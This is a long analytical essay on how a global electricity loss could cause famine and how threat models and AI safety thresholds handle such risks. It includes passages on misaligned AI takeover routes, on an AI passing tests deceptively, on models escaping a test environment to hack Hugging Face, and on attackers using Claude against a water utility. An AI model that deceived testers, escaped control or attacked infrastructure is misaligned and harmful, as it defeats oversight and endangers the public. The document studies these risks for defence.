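Pearce expects tractors and harvesters to stop within days or weeks, depending on how much fuel each farm has stored. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that farm machinery keeps running for a year after a worldwide loss of electricity. They estimate that the world would have 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, and farms use the equivalent of about 111 million tonnes of oil a year.

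Both could be right, because the diesel exists but much of it is stored far from the farms that need it, in tanks that people normally empty with electric pumps. It would last a year only if people found other ways to pump it out, reserved about three-quarters of it for farming and delivered it before the crops needed harvesting.

The damage would therefore depend heavily on the season. If a blackout came a few weeks before the wheat harvest and the combine harvesters ran out of fuel, a region could lose most of that year's grain. If it came just after the harvest, the barns would already be full, although maize harvested damp can go mouldy and become toxic if farmers can't dry it.

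Irrigation would fail at once wherever it relies on pumps. About a fifth of the world's cultivated land is irrigated, and that land produces 40% of the food. Fertiliser would take longer to run out. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that about 14 million tonnes of nitrogen would be left over from normal production, about 12% of the 119 million tonnes that farmers spread each year. A year later there would be none.

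Farmers would then depend on manure, which would be much scarcer because people would have slaughtered most livestock for food. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers keep one ox or cow for every five hectares to pull ploughs, and that each animal produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year. That gives each hectare 8 kilograms a year, compared with a world average of roughly 75 from factory-made fertilizer today.

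### How far harvests would fall

Pearce estimates that cereal yields would fall by 30–50% without new nitrogen fertiliser. Moersdorf and colleagues' estimates help to check this figure. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and used statistics to estimate how yields depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for differences in climate and soil. They then reduced those inputs to what would remain without industry, assuming that farmers would still have machinery and some chemicals in the first year but neither afterwards.

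| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The three cereals lose between 30% and 48%, almost exactly Pearce's range. But these losses also include the effects of less irrigation, fewer pesticides and eventually no machinery. Pearce's range therefore looks like a reasonable estimate for losing industry altogether, and probably a little high for losing nitrogen alone. Wheat comes closest to supporting the range for nitrogen alone, since its modelled yield falls by 45% between the highest nitrogen level and none.

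If industry stayed down, the true losses would probably be larger than the modelled ones. Moersdorf and colleagues had no good data on seeds. Many farmers buy new seed every year, and seed saved from hybrid maize may do poorly. Modern cattle aren't bred to pull ploughs, and few farmers in rich countries know how to work with them. An earlier estimate put the losses at 60%, assuming that yields would return to pre-industrial levels.

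The agreement between the two sets of figures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers behind them are connected. Pearce and David Denkenberger wrote a book on feeding people after a catastrophe. Denkenberger is also one of Moersdorf's co-authors and co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that studies such catastrophes. Most of the research on the loss of industry comes from this small group. They publish their methods and acknowledge odd results, such as a model in which rice grows better without pesticides, but few outsiders have repeated the work.

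The most productive regions would lose the most. In the model, average yields fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania once stocks run out, and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa loses about 26%, because many farmers there already use little fertiliser or machinery. The model tends to overestimate very low yields, so it may understate the risk to the poorest farms. People in African cities that depend on imported wheat could also go hungry, even if nearby villages harvested almost as much as usual.

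### From lost harvests to famine

A 40% smaller harvest would not mean that 40% of people starved. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, argue that pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare could feed everyone. With about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, that yield would provide 260 kilograms of dry grain each a year, or roughly 2,700 calories a day. A person needs about 2,100 on average, and the rest would have to cover seed, spoilage and feed for draft animals.

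That leaves little to spare, and it assumes that people eat the grain themselves instead of feeding it to livestock. Cole (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concludes much more optimistically that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over. People would need extra farmland and unusual foods, and would have to organise both quickly with poor communications.

Stored food would delay the worst shortages. World reserves typically last four to seven months. If they lasted five months and the next two harvests were 30% and 45% below normal, the first harvest would provide 8.4 months of food and the second 6.6. With the reserves, 1.4 months of food would be left after the first year, so the world would have eight months of food for the second. If people ate as they do now, the world as a whole would run short in the second year, but cities cut off from deliveries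 would run short in the first weeks.

How long the power stays off matters more than how many people lose it on the first day. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modeled the US food supply, linking the grid to fuel, the internet, transport and workers. If the grid recovered from severe damage within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. If recovery took a year, the country could face famine. In the more pessimistic case that Jehn describes, food availability drops below half its normal level.

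Blouin and colleagues tested their model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela and found that it reproduced the effects well. But Jehn describes that blackout as lasting a week, and the model could still be wrong about one that lasts a year. The model also can't predict whether people would share food.

Losing farms while keeping the power on would be a very different disaster. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) imagines the United States unable to grow crops or catch fish, and cut off from foreign trade, but with its people and factories unharmed. The country would have to learn to make food in factories before its reserves ran out. Its large food stocks would give it time, and its varied industry might keep working without imports. The paper acknowledges that a real disaster would hardly be so limited, since a war that destroyed harvests would also damage factories.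 The example still shows why electricity matters so much, because a country with power can distribute its food reserves and look for other ways to make food.

### What makes a failure last

A city that loses power usually gets electricity workers, spare parts and food from places that still have power. If the same fault, storm or attack hits every region at once, each needs the help that the others would have sent. This is the main reason to worry about shared causes, even when each local failure is small enough to fix.

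Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a severe pandemic could bring down the grid without any attack. Many power workers are ill, caring for relatives or afraid to come to work. Over several weeks, storms cause small blackouts that nobody has time to repair. Supply and demand on the grid drift out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. Phones, water and fuel production then fail, so companies can't deliver the parts needed to repair the grid.

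Repairs would therefore have to start with very few resources. Engineers call restarting a grid after a shutdown a "black start", a term that UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout* also applies to partial shutdowns. Jehn explains that engineers need communications to coordinate the grid, while the communications network needs the grid to recharge its batteries. When power returns, flat batteries and water heaters that have gone cold all draw on it at once, so engineers have to restore one small area at a time. Restoring each area takes people who can talk to one another.

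Manufacturers often build large power transformers to order, which currently takes 12 to 24 months. World food reserves would run out well before then if food production stopped. When one transformer fails, a spare may replace it or neighbouring transformers may take over its load, so the long wait is dangerous mainly when many fail together. The factories that make replacements also need electricity.

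Companies keep small stocks because storage is expensive, and food stocks are small for the same reason. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that building up several years' reserves could raise food prices and leave more people hungry now. Countries also buy much of their grain and fertiliser from a few large exporters. If one of these stopped exporting, others might ban exports too, for fear of being unable to import later, and people could go hungry even though the world had enough food.

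Losses can grow greatly as they pass along supply chains. A study summarised by ALLFED (2025) estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure but cut industrial output by as much as 25%. An undamaged factory may stop because it can't get one component. Output could therefore recover faster than the initial fall suggests if companies could restore or replace a few missing components, as German manufacturers did with ball bearings in the Second World War.

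### How quickly services have come back

Most blackouts end quickly. In April 2025 a power failure stopped trains and card payments across Spain and Portugal for most of a day, and engineers had restored 99% of the grid by the next day, according to Euronews (2025). Storms around Dallas in 2024 left more than 650,000 people without power, and some waited nearly a week for it to return. In 2013, workers took about a month to repair and improve a site in California where 17 transformers had stopped working.

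Ukraine has kept its grid running through years of attack, and South African farmers have lived with repeated planned power cuts. *Risk factors threatening the sustainability of crop farming in South Africa* reports damage to refrigerated goods, orchards and poultry, and reports that generators use too much expensive fuel for farms to rely on them for long. These losses are serious, but the farming industry still exists. People can adapt to a few hours without power each day much more easily than to losing it completely.

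These cases offer only limited reassurance, as does the world's large harvest in 2026 despite the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. They all happened while most of the world still had electricity and factories, and no modern country has gone a whole year without power. But researchers have also become less worried about some risks. In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues put the chance of losing nearly all the world's industry at between about 0.1% and 0.3% a year, citing extreme solar storms among the possible causes. Modelling described by ALLFED (2024) found that even a severe storm would cut off power to at most about 1% of people in Europe and North America, and that a global catastrophe from this cause was very unlikely.

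### From collapse to extinction

Denkenberger and colleagues study how terrible the loss of industry could be, but they consider it unlikely to cause human extinction directly. A famine that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people alive, and one that killed 99% would leave 80 million. Either would be the worst disaster in history. Extinction would require something to kill the survivors as well, including people on remote islands and in mountain villages who never depended on the grid.

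Hunger becomes less deadly as the population falls, provided that some harvest remains. In a region that lost three-quarters of its yield and all its imports, the land could still feed a quarter of the people it feeds now. Food reserves that would feed eight billion people for five months would feed one billion for more than three years, if the survivors could reach them and keep them from rotting.

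The population could fall well below the number that this arithmetic suggests farmers could support. Hungry families eat their seed grain and draft animals, and then can't plant the next crop. Refugees from the cities could strip the farms around them, and disease and fighting would kill people whom the land could have fed. But for everyone to die, this would have to happen everywhere, including places where farmers already save their own seed and plough with animals. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could get water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term.

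Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that survivors might not rebuild civilisation because people have already used up the coal, oil and metal ores that are easiest to reach, the climate might be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and survivors might lose knowledge for good. The first reason seems weaker for metals than for fuel, since landfills and abandoned cities would contain a lot of refined metal. Books might preserve knowledge, but many skills are unwritten, and people who have them might have nobody to teach if everyone is busy growing food.

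A long collapse would also leave people exposed to other dangers. A huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact might kill off a small, scattered population that could no longer store much food or send aid. Extinction might therefore come centuries after a collapse, from an unrelated cause.

To compare such dangers, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy on average. The mean estimate from an audience at a 2018 conference was 16%, and co-author Anders Sandberg's estimate was 7%. Both figures include futures in which people survive but never rebuild, or rebuild a worse society, so they aren't probabilities of extinction.

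The 16% figure is very rough. The audience chose between ranges, and the highest ran from 10% to 100%. Half the answers fell in that range, and the researchers counted each of them as 30%. Counting them as 10% would have given a mean of about 6%, and counting them as 100% would have given one over 50%. For a loss of only a tenth of the world's industry, the researchers used 13%, taken from a survey about a 10% food shortage, while Sandberg's estimate was 0.4%. Researchers don't yet know enough to say whether a partial collapse is a serious threat to the distant future.

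### If the attacks continue

Most of this research treats the disaster as a single event, after which people can start repairing things. A misaligned AI might keep attacking whatever they repaired, as Allied bombers did in Germany and Russia is doing in Ukraine.

Repeated attacks could turn a bad year into a permanent loss of industry. Stocks of fuel and food would run out, skilled workers would die or move away, and engineers might stop trying to restart a grid that an enemy could bring down again. Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as a chance to make hand tools and carts and learn older ways of farming, but repeated attacks would make this much harder, partly because gathering people and supplies in a few places would create new targets.

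Keeping the power off would do less harm to people who already live without it. An AI that wanted to kill subsistence farmers would have to reach them by other means, such as disease or armed machines, and would need its own supplies while it did so. The AI's industrial expansion could also take their land, whether or not it meant them harm. Continued attacks on infrastructure are therefore a stronger reason to expect that civilisation wouldn't recover than to expect extinction.

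People might turn off the power themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues mention a deliberate worldwide shutdown as a possible way to stop a rogue AI. If the equipment were undamaged, engineers could restart the grid far sooner than if they had to wait for new transformers, but they would have to be sure the AI was gone. A week's shutdown could kill many patients who depend on hospitals, and a year's could cause famine. Governments would have to decide how long to keep the power off before they knew whether the shutdown had worked.

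## How weak points are used in threat models

A year without electricity could cause a famine, but the risk also depends on how likely such a year is. To judge the risk, analysts build threat models, which spell out who or what could cause a harm, the steps and abilities it would take, and what could stop it. AI companies and lawmakers rely on this kind of reasoning to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

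### Working backwards from a harm

An analyst usually starts with a harm, such as a month without power in one region, and works backwards to the skills, people, money and time an attacker would need. The analyst looks for the step that would defeat most attackers, then asks who would want the blackout badly enough to try, what might interrupt the attack, and how quickly engineers could restore power. A reassuring answer at any point can greatly lower the estimated risk.

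Breaking a scenario into steps also helps people decide where to put safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps broad dangers as chains of cause and effect, so developers can design a test or safeguard for each stage.

Analysts can look for the hardest stage of an attack by comparing what each stage costs. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes measuring how far AI lowers the cost of each stage of typical attacks. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, with one difficult stage costing $600,000 and four easier ones costing $100,000 each. An AI that did one of the easier stages for free would save the attacker 10%, while one that did the difficult stage for free would save 60%. A high test score may therefore mean little if the test covers a stage that is already cheap for attackers.

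Motive matters as much as ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds separate models for different attackers. One is a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million, seeking ransoms that average about $1 million. Another is among the world's most capable hacking organisations and wants to be able to black out a large part of the US grid in a future crisis. It would aim to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. Neither attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, because the criminals need victims who can still pay and the hacking organisation wants to avoid a war.

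### A $100 billion blackout

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, applied this method to electricity in 2026. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from a harm of $100 billion and examines whether AI could help people cause it. The researchers estimate that causing this much harm would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week.

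That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. The estimate seems reasonable, since the US economy produces very roughly $250 per person per day. Some people would keep working through a blackout and others would catch up afterwards, which would reduce the loss, but spoiled food and damaged equipment would add to it. The cost per day would rise as the blackout went on, because hospitals and waterworks cope much better on the first day than on the seventh. So 50 million people without power for two weeks would probably lose more than 100 million without it for one.

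Other estimates are much higher. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge published a scenario in which a cyberattack cut power to 93 million Americans. SecurityWeek reported the cost as between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. At GovAI's rate, even the lower figure would correspond to about 18 days without power for everyone affected.

Lloyd's put the likelihood of such an attack at 1 in 200, according to Fortune (2015). If that means once in 200 years, there was about a 95% chance that none would happen in the eleven years since, so the absence of one is almost no evidence against the estimate.

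GovAI estimates that the $100 billion blackout would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. Measured in person-days, the worst recorded attack was equivalent to about 280,000 people losing power for six hours. No one can extend a trend that far with much confidence, so the researchers studied what an attack would require instead.

They looked at two ways of causing a blackout this large and found no single technical skill that attackers lack. The main obstacle was coordinating many different abilities at once, against dozens to hundreds of targets. For example, if an attack needed 100 separate operations and each had a 95% chance of success, they would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time. A real attack might survive a few failures, but an early mistake could also warn everyone else.

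GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it. An AI that could help unskilled people organise such a complicated attack would probably already pose other, more serious risks, which companies should have acted on first. The most capable states may be able to carry out the attack without AI. Outside active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, so it is unclear how much it would matter if AI made the attack easier.

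The researchers think a $10 billion attack may be a more useful threshold because it looks qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person, it would leave 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. More groups might be able to do this with some help from AI, so it would matter more whether a new system provided that help. A $10 billion blackout would still be about a thousand times worse than any recorded grid cyberattack.

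Johansmeyer (2025) is more sceptical. *Lights Out* compares several past blackouts and finds no significant civil unrest. It also finds that the blackouts caused by cyberattacks were less severe and easier to fix than people feared. Johansmeyer considers a cyberattack that cuts power to tens of millions of people highly improbable, and argues that the supposed chain from cyberattack to blackout to chaos "lacks historical support". This is good evidence that people tend to behave well in short blackouts, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because the states most able to cause a huge blackout have mostly had reasons not to.

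The GovAI study is about people misusing AI, and its conclusions change for a misaligned AI acting for itself. Millions of copies of one system might coordinate fairly easily, an advantage Karnofsky attributes to large populations of AIs. An AI might also care little about retaliation against cities but a lot about losing its electricity or being switched off. The study's findings about the grid would still apply, but its findings about what limits and deters attackers might not.

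### Whether anything could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a team that studied a far larger harm, human extinction. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. They examined three dangers that people often see as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

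Nuclear weapons alone would probably not kill everybody. Vermeer's team thinks that people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to do so, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.

The team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although one that would be very hard to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than about 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one in every two million people. The AI would also have to reach isolated communities, which would shut themselves off.

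Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to make a few hundred million tonnes of them while evading international monitoring.

Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need for any of this:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
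- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people, because a collapsing society would still leave survivors to find.

If any of the four abilities were missing, the attempt would fail. An AI would therefore need people's help at the start but none by the end, which fits the earlier argument that it would need robots before it attacked. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer still rejects halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain, and would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety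 research.

Critics of the RAND work reply that an AI already in control wouldn't need to hurry. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule, and defeating a country can take far fewer deaths than exterminating it. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's people, though the Dutch army was already losing, so the bombing was not the only cause. Once in control, an AI could use slow methods as well as fast ones. If it made the population shrink by 2% a year, eight billion people would become about 4,000 in roughly 700 years. Living in isolated villages would protect people much less from an enemy that had centuries to find them.

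This reply seems right about what an AI in control could do. It does not show that extinction is likely, because the takeover needs a separate argument, and an AI already in control might have little reason to kill the people it ruled. The AI would also have to meet Vermeer's last requirement for the whole 700 years. RAND's analysis is therefore better evidence that a sudden extinction would be difficult than that people would survive a takeover.

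### A chain of barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki examine what would have to go wrong with the safeguards, rather than choosing a weapon. They describe six barriers between a misaligned AI and a permanent loss for humanity.

For example, a power company might use AI to help run its grid. Alignment fails if the AI has a goal its developers didn't intend. Evaluation fails if testers miss this. Containment fails if the company gives the AI control of equipment it doesn't need for its job. A misaligned AI that could only read the meters might do no harm. Governance fails if regulators or managers allow the arrangement, perhaps because rival companies are doing the same. Intervention fails if the staff notice too late, or can't switch off the AI without causing a blackout themselves. Recovery fails if the damage is permanent.

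Real failures don't have to follow this order, and some would bypass several barriers. For example, an AI that faithfully helps a terrorist has no alignment problem of this kind. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step needs its own evidence. A good argument that an AI could cause a blackout doesn't show that people would fail to end it.

If six barriers each had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all six would fail one time in a million. Adding a 1% chance of something that defeats all six at once raises the risk to about 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may share infrastructure, institutions, information or mistaken assumptions. For instance, an AI that behaved well only during tests could mislead the testers, and through them the managers who decide how much to trust it. A blackout could stop engineers from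 communicating when they needed to intervene, and then slow their repairs.

They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of never recovering from it. In a simplified form, the total risk of extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment is

*P* = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the chance that people avoid all three permanent outcomes if it does, and *r* is the chance of a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of human control. If *p* were 2%, *Q* 80% and *r* 0.5%, the total would be 0.9%. More than half of that comes from *r* and would remain even if the world's power and food supplies were perfectly protected.

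The formula also helps explain why a higher recovery rate doesn't always mean a safer world. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover from 16 of the 20. If a new safeguard prevented 12 of those 16 catastrophes and one of the other four, seven would remain, and people would recover from four of them. The recovery rate would fall from 80% to 57%, even though the world would be safer.

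Sienicki and Sienicki give no figure for any of these chances. They suggest measuring smaller things, such as how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they restore services when the behaviour isn't stopped. Suppose people detect the behaviour in time in 80% of cases and stop it in 75% of those, or 60% overall. If they restored services in 90% of the remaining cases, 4% of all cases would end in lasting damage. Raising detection to 90% would reduce this to about 3.3%, while raising the recovery rate to 95% instead would reduce it to 2%. Companies and governments could estimate such rates from exercises and small incidents, although a good record with local failures would not show that people could cope with a worldwide one.

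### How companies set thresholds

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities or risks that would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. To set these thresholds, a company has to decide which abilities would make a given harm likely, so the thresholds depend on a threat model even if the company never publishes one.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares what companies wrote about cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's first threshold concerns how much a model adds to what attackers could achieve without generative AI. Anthropic wrote that the right threshold for cyberattacks was not yet clear, and version 3.0 of its policy later dropped the category without settling what the threshold should be.

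Some companies have used numbers. The table combines examples from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) with the harm that California's law on advanced AI, discussed below, treats as catastrophic.

| Where the number comes from | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cost of attacks | Tenfold reduction |
| Meta | Ability to find software flaws | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, on average |
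| OpenAI's 2023 draft, since changed | Productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks | More than doubled |
| xAI | Harm from an attack | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a single incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Doubling attackers' productivity might halve the cost of an attack, which is far less than Magic's tenfold reduction. In the earlier example of a $1 million attack, an AI that did the difficult stage for free would still cut the total cost only by a factor of 2.5. To reach Magic's threshold, it would have to make almost every stage cheaper. Such a threshold might be too high if one difficult stage is all that stops attackers.

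Thresholds based on harm have a different problem, because nobody knows exactly how much harm already occurs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a company promised to act when its model would increase that damage by a tenth, the threshold could be as low as $10 billion or as high as $100 billion. Abilities are easier to test, but a company then has to guess how much harm each one would lead to.

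### Thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers the most advanced AI models, identified by the amount of computing used to train them, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines the harm and requires large developers to write their own thresholds for the abilities that could cause it, so the state in effect sets the starting point of the threat model and the companies work backwards from it.

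The definition covers only cases in which an AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A misaligned AI that attacked a power grid would fit this definition if the damage were great enough. The same attack apparently would not fit if human hackers used AI to carry it out and supervised it closely. GovAI's scenario could therefore fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, depending on how much the hackers left to the AI.

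Blackout losses are also hard to count under SB 53. At GovAI's figure of $143 per person per day, a million people without power for a week would lose about $1 billion. But SB 53's financial test counts damage to or loss of property, and many blackout losses come from closed shops and idle factories. A long blackout would be more likely to meet the law's test through deaths and injuries.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

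These reporting rules did not cover an incident in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had no duty to disclose the incident but did so voluntarily. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

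The reporting gap shows that a threshold suited to defining a disaster may be reached too late to serve as a warning. Fifty deaths is a sensible threshold for a catastrophe, but people need to hear about an AI escaping its developer's control well before anyone dies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe California's law as a way of gathering evidence, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

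The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary counterpart in the EU. Companies can use its safety and security chapter to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, note that the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. The code allows that people could regain control, whereas an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the term for cases with no clear way to regain it. This matters for threat models because an AI that people could shut down after a week of blackouts would count as loss of control under the code's definition but perhaps not under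 the report's.

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less economic damage than US agencies require to treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in extinction. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a stand-in for severity and leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

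A takeover could therefore be very hard to place on any of these scales. An AI might gain control of the world while every power station kept running and the economy grew. If almost nobody died and nothing valuable was destroyed, the takeover would not meet a threshold based on deaths or dollars. SB 53 mentions an AI evading control, but treats it as catastrophic only when it could contribute to enough casualties or property damage. Threat models built around infrastructure are more useful for detecting some of the ways a takeover might happen than for detecting the takeover itself.

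### Where threat models go wrong

Like Greenblatt's estimates, many threat models multiply one guess by another. If a scenario has five steps and an analyst gives each a 50% chance, the total is about 3%. At 70% per step the total is 17%, and at 30% it is 0.2%. Two careful people who differ only moderately about each step could therefore disagree 70-fold about the total.

The steps may also depend on one another. An AI that had already fooled its testers, escaped its developer and recruited human helpers would probably be very capable, so it would be more likely than the average AI to manage the next step. Treating that step as independent of the earlier ones would underestimate the danger. Analysts can also underestimate the total by studying one route at a time. With twenty independent routes that each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

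Detail can create the opposite error, because each detail an analyst adds makes a story less probable but easier to believe. Blackouts are especially easy to picture because most people have lived through a short one. Vermeer's team chose its three dangers partly because people already thought of them as existential. A method like that could easily miss a slow famine caused by machines outbidding people for farmland.

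An intelligent adversary makes this harder, because it can avoid whatever defenders have prepared for. Suppose a misaligned AI can try only one of three routes to the same harm, with chances of success of 30%, 25% and 5%. Blocking the best route would lower its chance of success from 30% to 25%, while halving its chances on every route would lower it to 15%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking a step reduces the risk from one pathway, but defenders learn little about total risk until they have checked the others. This favours protections that work against many kinds of attack, such as tight limits on what an AI can access, or the ability to restore services whatever brought them down.

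Publishing a threat model can also help attackers, since a detailed account of which parts of a grid matter most can show them what to target. A misaligned AI could learn from a published threat model too, because developers may train AIs on public documents. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately describe causes and safeguards without describing methods of attack. Readers of GovAI's summary can similarly learn that coordination is the main obstacle without learning which equipment to attack.

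Keeping an analysis secret also has risks, because outsiders can't find its mistakes and a company might hide a weakness to avoid embarrassment. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. To limit these risks, it requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as that is safe, and to keep the full version for five years. Even full publication wouldn't ensure that a power company acted on a warning, so analysts who find a particular weakness also need to tell the engineers who can fix it.

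## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about ability and intent

Threat models need evidence about both an AI system's ability, meaning what it can accomplish when it tries or when somebody directs it, and its intent, meaning what it is trying to bring about. If a criminal uses an AI to break into a waterworks, we learn something about the AI's ability, but the intent to do harm was the criminal's.

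A misaligned AI would need both ability and intent to attack the systems that keep people alive. Recent evidence about ability is much stronger than evidence about intent. The two are easy to confuse because a break-in can look the same from outside no matter who wanted it.

### Attackers who use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. Suspected Chinese state hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to carry out the attack, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

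That winter an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations and steal large amounts of data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that in January 2026 the attacker entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area and told Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude found a server linked to the equipment that runs the waterworks, identified it as important and tried many times to log in, but every attempt failed. Investigators found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

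The attacker had not set out to find industrial equipment and showed little understanding of it. But Claude was working for someone who wanted to know what was valuable in the network, and a hired hacker who knew about waterworks would probably have pointed to the same server, so the case doesn't show that Claude itself chose to attack a water supply. It does show that an attacker no longer needs to know about waterworks to find such a target. Some utilities may have been safer than their security justified because most intruders didn't recognize the equipment they had reached.

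Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The methods were already public, but the AI did in hours what would normally take days or weeks. Dragos concluded that current models don't give attackers new abilities against industrial systems, and said it has not seen attackers use AI that disrupts infrastructure on its own. Because Dragos sells monitoring tools and could profit from alarm, this conclusion is more believable, but its advice that utilities need more monitoring deserves a little more caution.

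In August 2026 five US government agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery such as pumps. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists energy, water, chemicals, and food and agriculture among the most targeted sectors. The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, and judged that the attackers were probably exploring and practising so they could cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mostly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

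Other attackers have already done physical damage. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported in October that over six months attackers had disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-fired power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The Telegraph blamed Iran-backed hackers for the British shutdown, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned that Iran-linked groups were already attacking controllers in the United States in April.

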